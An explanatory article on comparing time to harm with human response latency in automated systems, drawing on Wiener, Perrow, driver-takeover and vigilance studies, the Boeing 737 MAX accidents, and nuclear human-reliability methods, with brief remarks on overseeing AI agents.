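# Time to harm and human response time in automated systems

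## What is compared when harm is set against human response time?

When an automated system goes wrong, the damage usually takes time to build up, and the people in charge take time to stop it. Whether they can prevent the harm depends on which time is shorter. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this problem early on in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* (1960). Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, argued that people can't always step in and change what machines do, though it was commonly assumed that they could because people build them.

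Wiener accepted that people can in theory criticize what a machine does, but he objected that their criticism may come too late. A machine can escape its owner's control without being cleverer than the owner if it finishes the job before the owner understands how it is doing it. In Wiener's first example, a car may already have hit the wall by the time its driver has sensed the danger and reacted.

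His second example was a bottle factory whose owner has set it to produce as much as possible. Unsaleable stock bankrupts the owner, who learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier.

The driver is late by perhaps a second and the factory owner by half a year. The factory runs slowly enough for a person to switch it off, but the owner acts late, presumably because news that nobody is buying travels slowly. The problem in both cases is relative speed, and even a slow process can get ahead of its overseer if the overseer is slower. Wiener himself made the general point that difficulties arise whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. However, both of his cases are imaginary, and he measured nothing. Applying the idea to a real system requires specifying exactly which times to compare.

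### The terms of the comparison

*Time to harm* is the time from the start of a fault to damage that people cannot cheaply undo. *Response latency* is the time from the start of the same fault until a human action takes effect. It has five parts:

response latency = noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + the system's own lag

The last part is easy to forget. It covers whatever happens between the human action and its result, such as the distance a car travels after the driver has pressed the brake. Subtracting one time from the other gives the *time margin*:

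time margin = time to harm − response latency

If the margin is negative, the human action comes too late.

Wiener gave good reasons for counting the mental steps along with the physical ones. He wrote that human action is "a feedback action", meaning that it depends on information about what is going on. He compared an uninformed operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because the body does not report its own position. A working off switch is of little use to someone who does not know when to press it. Someone who knows that something is wrong may still need time to find out how to stop it. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to search his master's books for the right spell, he might have drowned before finding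 it.

An operator can sometimes skip the step of understanding the problem and hit the emergency stop at the first odd noise. This works only if the system has a *safe state*, a condition in which it can wait without doing further harm, as a bottle factory can when it is switched off. An aircraft in mid-flight has no safe state.

The *damage rate* is how fast losses grow while the fault continues, and it determines how much harm a late response allows. Losses may grow steadily, as when a faulty trading program loses a little on every order, or they may keep doubling or come all at once. A factory owner who acts a week late has a week's extra bottles to get rid of, whereas a driver who brakes half a second late may wreck the car. A negative margin is therefore a poor guide to the size of a loss unless the damage rate is also known.

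The *point of no return* is the moment after which stopping the system no longer prevents the harm. For the driver, it comes when the distance to the wall equals the braking distance. In simple cases like this one, it precedes the damage by exactly the system's own lag, but it can come much earlier. Once a program has emailed the wrong file to a stranger, switching the program off does not prevent the harm, even if the stranger does not open the file until the next day.

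### Why reversibility matters as much as speed

Wiener warned about machinery whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete. Irrevocability matters as much as speed, because time to harm runs until the damage becomes hard to undo. A designer can therefore lengthen the time to harm without slowing the machine. For example, a program that writes emails could hold each one in an outbox for ten minutes instead of sending it at once, which would give its user ten more minutes to catch a mistake.

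How cheap it must be to undo what a system has done is a judgement, and it depends on who pays. An owner of the bottle factory with plenty of cash could sell a month's surplus at a loss and carry on, while an owner deep in debt could not. The same machines would therefore have a different time to harm under each owner.

David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology in the early 1980s, considered a decision easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake's costs are small and can be removed quickly. Croy (1996) quotes and criticises this definition, which combines speed and reversibility, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Collingridge also allowed for the time each adjustment to a system takes to become effective. He concluded that people should prefer systems that are easy to correct, since mistakes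 are bound to happen.

Croy objects that making errors easy to catch and reverse costs money, and a developer cannot spend the whole budget on it. The right amount to spend depends on how frequent and severe the errors will be, which Collingridge held nobody can predict for a new technology. Croy adds that when a problem is pressing, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible course can be more reasonable. This seems right, since even the outbox delays good emails along with bad ones, and somebody has to decide whether the extra ten minutes are worth it. But the objection is about how much to spend on reversibility, and reversible damage still gives people longer to respond.

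*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that only 0.8 percent of the actions AI agents took through the company's public programming interface appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. (An agent here is an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages.) The figure is encouraging, but Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions and had to judge each one in isolation. The count could easily miss a series of individually harmless steps whose combined effect is permanent.

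### Tight coupling, and who is watching

How long a fault takes to do harm depends a good deal on how the parts of a process are connected. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the standard account in *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued 1999), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In a process with *tight coupling*, one step quickly forces the next. Such processes, Perrow wrote, "cannot wait or stand by until attended to". A reaction in a chemical plant, for example, continues whether or not anyone is ready for it. In tightly coupled processes, the steps follow a fixed order, there is one way to reach the goal, and supplies, equipment and staff have little slack. Designers must plan any buffers in advance. According to a summary by the US health research agency, AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, such a process must finish within a certain period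 once it starts.

In a loosely coupled process, people can wait, change the order of the steps, or improvise a substitute. Perrow gives the example of a university in *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia article. If a teacher is absent, somebody else can take the class, and if a dean makes a bad decision, the university can delay or retract it.

Perrow distinguished coupling from complexity, by which he meant the tendency of small failures to interact in unexpected ways. Tight coupling shortens the time to harm, while complexity lengthens the response because operators cannot tell what is happening for some critical period. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when a part fails, people can see what has gone wrong but may still be unable to do anything about it. A university is complex, and its staff may take months to understand a problem, but they usually have that long before it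 causes harm. Nuclear plants worried Perrow because they are both tightly coupled and complex.

Perrow's account lists tendencies without giving times in seconds or minutes, so it indicates whether a time margin is likely to be larger or smaller, but not by how much. Coupling can also change. In Perrow's own example, separation rules and narrow routes gave air traffic control more slack than it once had. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a critique from MIT, calls his theory unnecessarily pessimistic about how well people can deal with such systems.

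The time margin is the time to harm minus the response latency, so it depends on people as well as the machine. Response latency varies with who is watching, what their instruments show them and what their training has taught them to expect. At Three Mile Island, four failures interacted. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators followed their training, which made things worse. More than half of the reactor core melted. Perrow credits saving the rest to the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident and looked at the situation afresh. This is one case, and nobody can rerun it without the newcomer, but it suggests that engineering drawings alone would not have been enough to work out the plant's time margin.

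The accident also shows why response latency runs until an action *takes effect*, rather than until the first attempt. Perrow describes a tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, that scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. Oil leaked through the pump room into the hot engine room, gave off gas and exploded. Several minutes passed before the crew knew there was a fire. They turned water hoses on it, perhaps not realising that oil was burning. The water spread the oil, so this first attempt did not end the response latency.

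### In the loop and on the loop

People can oversee an automated system in two ways, and a slow human response does a different kind of damage in each. The usual names for them come from the debate about robotic weapons. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012), which argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, calls a weapon "human-in-the-loop" if it can select targets and use force only on a human command. A weapon is "human-on-the-loop" if it can do both by itself while an operator watches and can override it, and out of the loop if it acts with no human input. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law article on the US Defense Department's use of AI, still defines on the loop the same way.

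Outside the military, a *human in the loop* must approve an action before the system takes it. A slow response delays the action, but a faulty action does no harm while it awaits approval. A *human on the loop* watches a system that acts by itself, so any harm continues until that person intervenes. The time margin therefore matters most for a human on the loop.

Waiting for approval can also cause harm, however, because events continue while the machine is held back. Human Rights Watch notes that many countries have defensive weapons that respond automatically to incoming munitions. If an operator had to approve each shot, the missile might land before the approval came. Approval can also become a formality if the person clicks yes without looking.

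Human Rights Watch counts an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the weapon is effectively out of the loop. A negative time margin is one way this can happen, because even an operator with a screen and an override button will reliably act too late to prevent the damage.

People often stop approving each action in advance as they grow used to a system. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, asks its user by default to approve each action. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was above 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in, which seems fair.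 But the interruption rate does not measure whether the interruptions came in time. Once users have switched to automatic approval, a mistake can grow during the minutes they spend catching up.

### One fault, minute by minute

In a hypothetical town, the waterworks automatically adds alkali to the water to protect the pipes. The treated water takes 40 minutes to cross a holding tank before it enters the mains. At 10:00 a sensor fails and wrongly shows that the water is far too acidic, so the controller starts adding too much alkali. The fault has started, but no bad water has left the works. The damage rate is steady and low, at three cubic metres of spoiled water a minute, which the staff can drain away. The time to harm is 40 minutes, because the first spoiled water will reach the mains at 10:40, and the staff cannot easily recover it from there.

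The operator is on the loop. She sees an alarm at 10:12 (noticing, 12 minutes). By 10:20 she has worked out that the sensor is wrong and the water was fine (understanding, 8 minutes). She rings her supervisor, and at 10:25 they agree to shut the works down (deciding, 5 minutes). She finds the right screen and enters the command at 10:27 (acting, 2 minutes). The outlet valve then takes 5 minutes to close (system lag). At 10:32 the works is in a safe state, with the outlet shut, the dosing pump off and the town supplied from its water tower. The response latency is 32 minutes and the time margin is 8 minutes. The point of no return was 10:35, the last moment at which a command could close the valve by 10:40.

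At night one operator covers three plants and gets to the alarm at 10:25. Every later step takes as long as it did by day, so the valve closes at 10:45. The machinery is unchanged, but the margin is now minus five minutes, and 15 cubic metres of bad water are in the mains.

The holding tank keeps this system from being tightly coupled. Without it, the spoiled water would reach the mains almost at once, and neither shift could respond in time. The town could instead put the operator in the loop by requiring approval before the controller raises the dose beyond some limit. A slow response from the night operator would then delay the extra alkali. That delay would be harmless unless the water really had turned acidic, in which case the town would get under-treated water while the controller waited for approval.

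The town could also install *automatic protection*, a device that stops or limits a process without waiting for a person. For example, a second sensor in the tank could close the valve by itself. The engineers would have to place the sensor more than five minutes' flow upstream of the outlet, because the valve closes no faster when a sensor triggers it than when the operator does.

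## How quickly can people notice a fault and act on it?

The waterworks example used invented times of 32 minutes by day and 45 minutes by night for the operator to stop the bad water. Measured response times range from about a fifth of a second to many minutes. Much of the difference depends on whether people expect the signal and already know what to do.

### Simple reactions and choices

The quickest response is a *simple reaction*, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. Francis Galton, who first measured simple reactions in the nineteenth century, reported times below 190 milliseconds for young people responding to something they saw. Recent large studies have found slower times, which differ markedly between laboratories. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) attributes part of this to delays in the computers that run the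 tests.

*Differential Functional Changes in Visual Performance during Acute Exposure to Microgravity Analogue*, which measured reactions in different body positions, reports that published average reaction times range from 200 to 600 milliseconds. Most responses are fairly quick, but there is a long tail of slow ones, which may reflect distraction or tiredness. When a person has to stop a machine, these slow responses matter more than the average because they are the ones that come too late.

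Reactions also slow down when several signals are possible and each needs its own response. The psychologist William Edmund Hick measured this in 1952 with lamps and matching keys. Hick's law, as psychologists now call it, gives the average reaction time T for n equally likely signals:

T = b × log₂(n + 1)

The constant b depends on the person and the task. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that no signal comes. Suppose someone takes 0.2 seconds to respond with one lamp and one key. Since log₂(2) is 1, b is 0.2 seconds. With seven lamps and seven keys, log₂(8) is 3, so the same person should take 0.6 seconds. With fifteen of each, the time should be 0.8 seconds, so roughly doubling the choices adds only a third to the time.

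Hick's law describes people who know every signal in advance and have practised the response to each. An operator facing an unfamiliar fault must first work out what the signal means, so the 1.6 seconds the formula gives for picking the right response to any of 255 alarms is too short for a real control room.

### Taking back the wheel

Automated cars provide the most data on how people take over from a machine. Some of these cars drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle, then warn the driver to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from the warning, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

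The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers under each condition. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, which does not include the variation among individual drivers within each group. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In another study, drivers who had to brake for an obvious red stop sign took only 0.87 seconds.

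Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same studies to find out what slows drivers down. The figures for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies.

| Conditions compared | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, against not holding one | 1.33 s slower |
| Hands-free visual task, against no other task | 0.29 s slower |
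| Eyes closed beforehand, against staying alert | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic, against none | 0.49 s slower |
| Long time to respond, against a short time | 1.35 s slower |
| Warning, against no warning | 0.58 s faster |
| Warning by sound or vibration, against a visual warning only | 1.41 s faster |
| Second takeover, against the first | 1.00 s faster |

Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time available. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast people can respond from how fast they think they need to. When they have time to spare, drivers check the mirrors or adjust their seating position before they take over. In an earlier review, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds where drivers had 3 seconds available, and 3.04 seconds where they had 7. Four more seconds of warning therefore left only about two more seconds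 to spare. A designer cannot calculate the time margin by subtracting a fixed human delay from the time to harm, because the delay partly depends on the time to harm.

The 2.72 seconds is also an optimistic figure to subtract. It runs from the warning or the event to the driver's first input, so it leaves out any delay before the car detects its own problem and the time the car then takes to slow or turn. Zhang and colleagues point out that studies also excluded drivers who never reacted from their averages. They caution that crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and decline to recommend any warning time as safe.

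Newer work mostly adds reasons for caution. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, gives the same average and range as Zhang and colleagues, so it should not count as a second measurement. It also says that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, which matters because only five of the 129 studies used real cars. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds reported by Eriksson and Stanton for non-critical situations, again with a long tail of slow responses. Eriksson and Stanton argued that researchers should publish the whole distribution, which seems right because a designer who knew only the average could not tell how many drivers would need 20 seconds.

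Drivers can also take the wheel before they understand what is happening on the road. A driver might grab the wheel within two seconds and swerve into a car in the next lane. Several studies in the meta-analysis found that drivers with a high mental workload and little warning responded quickly but dangerously, with severe braking or steering. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* notes that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover is safe, because safety also depends on how well the driver understands the situation. A short takeover time may be a bad sign, because drivers respond fastest when they are closest to a crash.

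### Waiting for something to happen

Participants in these experiments usually know that something will happen soon, whereas an operator watching a reliable machine may wait weeks for a fault. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed faint signals on long watches. He published the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948).

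Mackworth's volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step a second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the *vigilance decrement*.

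Later research confirmed the effect. Teichner (1974) reviewed studies of simple visual signals and found that at least half of the decline happened within the first 15 minutes. See, Howe and colleagues (1995) combined 42 studies and found that observers often became worse at telling signals from background events, not just more reluctant to report them. The size of this loss depended on the task.

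The clock test is duller than most jobs, and the volunteers had little at stake, so its percentages may not apply to a control room. However, 24 signals an hour is far more than most operators of reliable machines see. Mackworth also found that volunteers avoided the decline if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or if they were told about their hits and misses. Missing a signal can do more damage than reacting slowly, because the operator then doesn't notice the fault until another signal comes or the harm becomes obvious.

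The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people less ready to step in. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch for failures and handle whatever they could not automate. People are bad at this kind of watching, as Mackworth had shown. They also lose the skills they need to take over, because the machine does the everyday work that would have kept them in practice. An operator who takes over only when something goes wrong is therefore probably less skilled than usual, even though the situation requires more skill.

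Bainbridge also argued that operators need to know the current state of the process. Operators who controlled industrial plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called in by an alarm has no time to do this. The problem may also have gone unnoticed because the machine compensated for it until it no longer could. And if a computer has the job because it decides faster or better than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely have to act.

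A reliable machine fails less often, which may outweigh a slower response to each failure. Bainbridge did not quantify this trade-off. The driving studies weakly support the claim that people become less ready. Drivers whose cars did the monitoring for them took over in 2.80 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 seconds for drivers who had to watch the road. But the first group also tended to have longer warnings and to be doing other things, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may explain the difference.

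### Four seconds in the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers have to assume how fast pilots will respond before any airline has flown the aircraft. Boeing's assumption for the 737 MAX was badly wrong. A program called MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings set it off on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed soon after takeoff, killing all 346 people on board.

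The assumption came from US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for test flights. Test pilots who test a malfunction must wait before correcting it, often one second to represent recognition and three more to represent reaction. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators that reviewed the certification, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that manufacturers seemed to treat the four seconds as a prediction of how quickly any pilot would respond correctly. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) gives the assumption as three seconds, apparently leaving out the second for recognition.

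MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second. In four seconds the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot should have been able to overcome. After a little over nine seconds it would reach MCAS's limit of 2.5 degrees, so a delay of about five more seconds could more than double the displacement the pilot had to correct.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second figure. The three-second reaction time dated from decades earlier, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. The panel doubted that crews still did so now that automation was more reliable, a concern much like Bainbridge's.

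Boeing had its own evidence that pilots might be slower. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*. Boeing mentioned the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but could find no record of having told the FAA. The test shows that four seconds was not a safe upper limit even for a professional test pilot, though one pilot's result cannot show how long pilots usually take.

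The crews in service took even longer. The same fault occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had different pilots. According to ThePrint, those pilots took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise what was happening and stop MCAS. The captain turned off the motor that moved the stabilizer, turned it back on, saw the problem return, and turned it off for good. The crew then flew on to their destination, adjusting the stabilizer by hand.

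The next day's crew never found this solution. According to flight recorder data in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019), MCAS first pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the pilots used switches on their control columns to bring it back up. About five seconds after they finished, MCAS pushed it down again. Later in the flight it did so more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots countered each movement, though only partly for the last few.

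On the Ethiopian flight, the first nose-down movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to correct it about three seconds after it ended. The first correction therefore came roughly 12 seconds after the movement began, three times the assumed figure, and was only partial. After a second movement, the crew discussed the cutoff switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still out of balance, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. Half a minute before the crash, the recorder showed signs that the motor was on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

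In both accidents the pilots countered the fault several times but did not remove its cause in time. The four-second assumption did not account for the gap between countering a symptom and stopping its cause. Each correction gave the Lion Air crew some time but probably also distracted them from finding the cause. The control forces could also grow. AirInsight, which reprints findings of the Indonesian investigation, reports that repeated activations without enough correction could eventually leave pilots unable to hold the aircraft level with the column alone.

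After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA tended to blame the pilots. A procedure for a runaway stabilizer already existed, and it had worked on the flight the day before. But airlines' pilots had not been told that MCAS existed. An FAA directive explained the procedure to them after the crash, yet the Ethiopian crew still could not save their aircraft four months later. The Indonesian investigators' final report, the KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), found that the assumptions about how crews would respond "turned out to be incorrect" (quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*).

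### What the laboratory leaves out

Surprise is one reason the assumption failed. A test pilot knows which malfunction is coming and how to correct it, while an airline pilot on a routine flight expects none. The Joint Authorities Technical Review cites FAA studies in which private and other non-airline pilots took many seconds and sometimes many minutes to recognise and respond to malfunctions. Surprise cannot explain the whole delay, however, because active airline pilots in a NASA study also took substantially longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event.

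Another reason is that faults often set off several alarms at once. Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabilizer but did not reproduce the faulty sensor reading that caused the movement in the real flights. That reading also made the captain's control column shake and triggered warnings that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Asking air traffic control for their altitude and speed took part of the Lion Air crew's attention. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how so many alerts would affect the pilots' response. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that an alert that could have pointed to the disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the fleet.

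In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Where Boeing and other manufacturers had assumed that pilots would respond to a fault immediately and correctly, they should consider every alert the fault could trigger and change designs, procedures or training where needed. The FAA should develop validated methods for testing such assumptions, require their use, set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots what to deal with first, and tell foreign regulators about the problem. These measures would make assumed response times more realistic, but no single number would fit every fault. Even after the Lion Air crash, the FAA's risk analysis assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly, which the House committee thought far too optimistic.

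The shaking column was also a false alarm, since it warns of a stall and neither aircraft was stalling when the shaking began. People learn to discount alarms that are often wrong, an effect that a reaction-time test cannot measure if every light means "press the button". Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave volunteers a task to do while alarms of varying reliability went off, and most responded to a share of the alarms that roughly matched the share that were genuine. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but if only a quarter of the alarms are real, someone who answers a quarter of them will miss most of the real ones.

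In reaction-time tests, the person being tested is also already present. The operator of an automated plant may be on another floor, and someone who leaves an AI agent running overnight may be asleep. When the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009, the captain was on a rest break and two other pilots were at the controls. French investigators found that he returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half later, which left him less than three minutes to understand what was happening before the aircraft hit the sea. The newcomer at Three Mile Island, by contrast, arrived after two hours, when part of the reactor core could still be saved.

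## How is the gap between harm and response calculated?

In the waterworks example, the time margin was 8 minutes by day and minus 5 minutes at night. In a real plant, the margin varies more than this because crews work at different speeds and the same fault can develop quickly or slowly. Safety engineers therefore estimate how likely the response is to come too late, instead of relying on a single margin.

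The main method is the *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment* (IDHEAS-ECA), which staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2022. Analysts use it to estimate the probability that nuclear plant operators will fail to do something that safety depends on, such as starting a pump. Operators can fail because they run out of time or because they make a mistake. Analysts calculate these two probabilities separately, then combine them.

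### Where each clock starts

The *system time window* runs from the start of the event, such as a reactor trip (automatic shutdown), until the operators' action would no longer help, for example because the reactor core is already damaged. Operators cannot respond until they have a cue, such as an alarm, so analysts subtract the delay before operators acknowledge the cue. The remainder is the *time available*.

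The *time required* starts at the cue. It covers detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and doing it, including any walk to the equipment. It ends only when the plant reaches the condition the operators intended. The NRC stresses this because cooling a reactor to the required temperature usually takes much longer than starting to cool it.

time available = system time window − delay before the cue

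time margin = time available − time required

The system time window corresponds to the time to harm, and the delay and the time required together make up the response latency. The NRC subtracts the delay from the time to harm instead of adding it to the response, which gives the same margin. On the waterworks' day shift, the window was 40 minutes and the operator saw the alarm after 12, so she had 28 minutes available. Her response and the valve's operation required 20 minutes, which left the same 8-minute margin as before. Ignoring the delay and comparing the 20 minutes with the full 40 would wrongly give a margin of 20 minutes.

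### The chance of being late

IDHEAS-ECA treats the time required and the time available as probability distributions, which describe how likely each possible duration is. The probability of a late response, Pt, is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available:

Pt = ∫ [1 − F(t)] f(t) dt, for t from 0 to infinity

Here f(t) is the probability density of the time available, and F(t) is the probability that the operators finish within time t. For each possible time available, the formula weights the probability that the operators need longer by how likely that time is, then adds up the results.

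The calculation is simpler if both times follow normal distributions (bell curves) and are independent of each other:

Pt = 1 − Φ[(mean time available − mean time required) / √(s₁² + s₂²)]

The standard deviations s₁ and s₂ measure how much the two times vary, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The same formula works for time to harm and response latency, as long as both are measured from the fault.

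Suppose the response latency averages 10 minutes with a standard deviation of 3, and the time to harm averages 15 minutes with a standard deviation of 2. The margin then averages 5 minutes, with a standard deviation of √(9 + 4), or about 3.6 minutes. A margin of zero is about 1.4 standard deviations below the average, so the response has about an 8 percent chance of being late.

If the standard deviation of the latency rises to 6 minutes, the average margin is still 5 minutes, but the chance of being late rises to about 21 percent. An engineer would have to increase the average margin by nearly 4 minutes to get back to 8 percent without making the crews more consistent. Training the slowest crews may therefore prevent more late responses than making every crew slightly faster.

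The bell curve is a rough approximation because it allows negative times. With a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 6, about 5 percent of response times would be below zero. Nuclear crews, like the volunteers in reaction-time tests, have a long tail of slow responses. The NRC therefore recommends a lognormal distribution for the time required, which has such a tail and no negative values. In the example with the larger spread, using a lognormal response time with the same mean and standard deviation lowers the chance of being late from 21 percent to about 17. But if the time to harm averaged 25 minutes, it would raise the chance from 1 percent to about 3. The long tail matters most when a late response is unlikely, which is usually the case engineers care about.

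The two times may also depend on each other. Drivers take longer to respond when they have more time. Y. James Chang, who helped develop IDHEAS-ECA, points out in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (2024) that operators in a nuclear plant can change the time available by their own actions, such as adjusting the flow of water to the steam generators. Chang suggests that simulating the operators and the plant together may account for this dependence better.

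### Mistakes as well as delays

Pt assumes that people work at a normal pace and make no mistakes. The probability of a mistaken response, Pc, assumes that they have enough time. The probability that the action fails for either reason is:

P = 1 − (1 − Pt)(1 − Pc)

If Pt is 8 percent and Pc is 10 percent, the action fails about 17 percent of the time. This is slightly less than the sum of the two, because adding them would count cases with both kinds of failure twice.

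To estimate Pc, analysts consider failures of detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. They give each relevant kind of failure a base probability that depends on how familiar the situation is, how good the information is and how complex the task is. They then increase this probability for other conditions, such as poor training or fatigue. The increases are added rather than multiplied, so if one condition would triple the base probability and another would double it, together they multiply it by four. Analysts can lower the result if the crew has a realistic chance of catching the mistake. Time pressure counts towards Pc because it makes people more likely to err.

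*Human Reliability Analysis of See-and-Flee Actions* (Franklin, Grasso and Levine, 2022) applies the method to a hypothetical worker in a small room where uranium hexafluoride, a toxic and corrosive gas, starts to leak. The worker has 60 seconds from the start of the leak to get out. The door is three metres away and takes two seconds to open after the worker presses a button.

The three analysts had no measured escape times, so each estimated the shortest and longest plausible times. They combined the lowest and highest estimates into a range of 10 to 52 seconds and chose a normal distribution with a mean of 31 seconds and a standard deviation of 10.5. This gave a Pt of about 0.3 percent. But Pc was 19.7 percent, so the worker had about a 20 percent chance of failing to escape in time.

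Most of Pc came from the chance that the worker would stay to finish a routine task, because abandoning it could leave the facility in an unsafe condition. A worker who does this leaves too late, but the failure counts towards Pc rather than Pt. A small Pt therefore does not mean that people will probably act in time. The combined probability is usually a better guide to whether people can stop a fault before it does harm.

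### How much a late response costs

Pt treats a response that is one minute late the same as one that is an hour late, so it leaves out the damage rate. If damage doubles at regular intervals, its size when the response takes effect is:

damage = initial damage × 2^(response latency / doubling time)

If damage doubles every 3 minutes, it doubles five times during a 15-minute latency and reaches 32 times its initial level. During a 9-minute latency, it doubles three times and reaches 8 times that level. Responding 6 minutes sooner therefore prevents three quarters of the final damage. If losses grew from zero at a constant rate, the same 6 minutes would prevent only 40 percent.

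Variation in response latency also becomes more harmful. If damage doubles every 3 minutes and every response takes exactly 10 minutes, the damage grows about tenfold. If latency instead follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 3 minutes, the average damage grows about 13-fold. With a standard deviation of 6 minutes, it grows about 26-fold, because slow responses add far more damage than fast ones prevent. Using the average latency in the formula would therefore underestimate the average damage.

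The result is also very sensitive to the doubling time. If damage doubles every 2 minutes instead of 3, it grows by a factor of about 180 during a 15-minute latency. Doubling must eventually stop, at the latest when nothing is left to damage, so the formula is most useful early in a fault.

### Time limits in chemical plants, cars and reactors

Engineers in other industries compare the same two times, but their rules usually set limits instead of requiring a probability. The international standard IEC 61511, which covers safety systems in plants such as refineries, uses the term *process safety time* for what is essentially the time to harm, measured from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event that follows if no safety function acts. An automatic shutdown system must detect the problem, act and take effect within that time, and many engineers aim to use no more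 than half of it.

A human operator has less time than this, because the alarm usually sounds some time after the fault begins. Suppose a tank is 60 percent full when a valve sticks open and the level starts rising by 2 percentage points a minute. The tank will overflow in 20 minutes. If the alarm sounds at 80 percent, the operator has 10 minutes left to notice it, work out what is wrong, act and wait for the flow to stop. Setting the alarm at 70 percent would give the operator 15 minutes but would probably cause more false alarms, which people learn to take less seriously.

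ISA-18.2, an American standard for managing alarms, defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response from an operator. When engineers review an alarm, they work out what the operator should do and how long the operator has to do it. If the time is too short, they need an earlier alarm or automatic protection. Without this check, designers can add an alarm and assume they have dealt with the hazard.

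For cars, the international standard ISO 26262 defines the *fault-tolerant time interval* as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The car's electronics must detect the fault and put the car in a safe state, or at least a safe temporary mode, within this interval. If a fault makes the power steering pull to one side, the interval may be a fraction of a second. Drivers usually need longer than that to take over, so the car would have to handle such a fault automatically.

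ISO 26262 considers drivers separately, through a rating called *controllability*. Engineers judge how many drivers or other people involved could avoid the harm. A situation is "simply controllable" if at least 99 percent could, "normally controllable" if at least 90 percent could, and "difficult to control or uncontrollable" if fewer could. A worse rating can lead to stricter safety requirements for the electronics. These categories are much coarser than a calculated Pt, but engineers using them must consider the slowest drivers as well as the average one.

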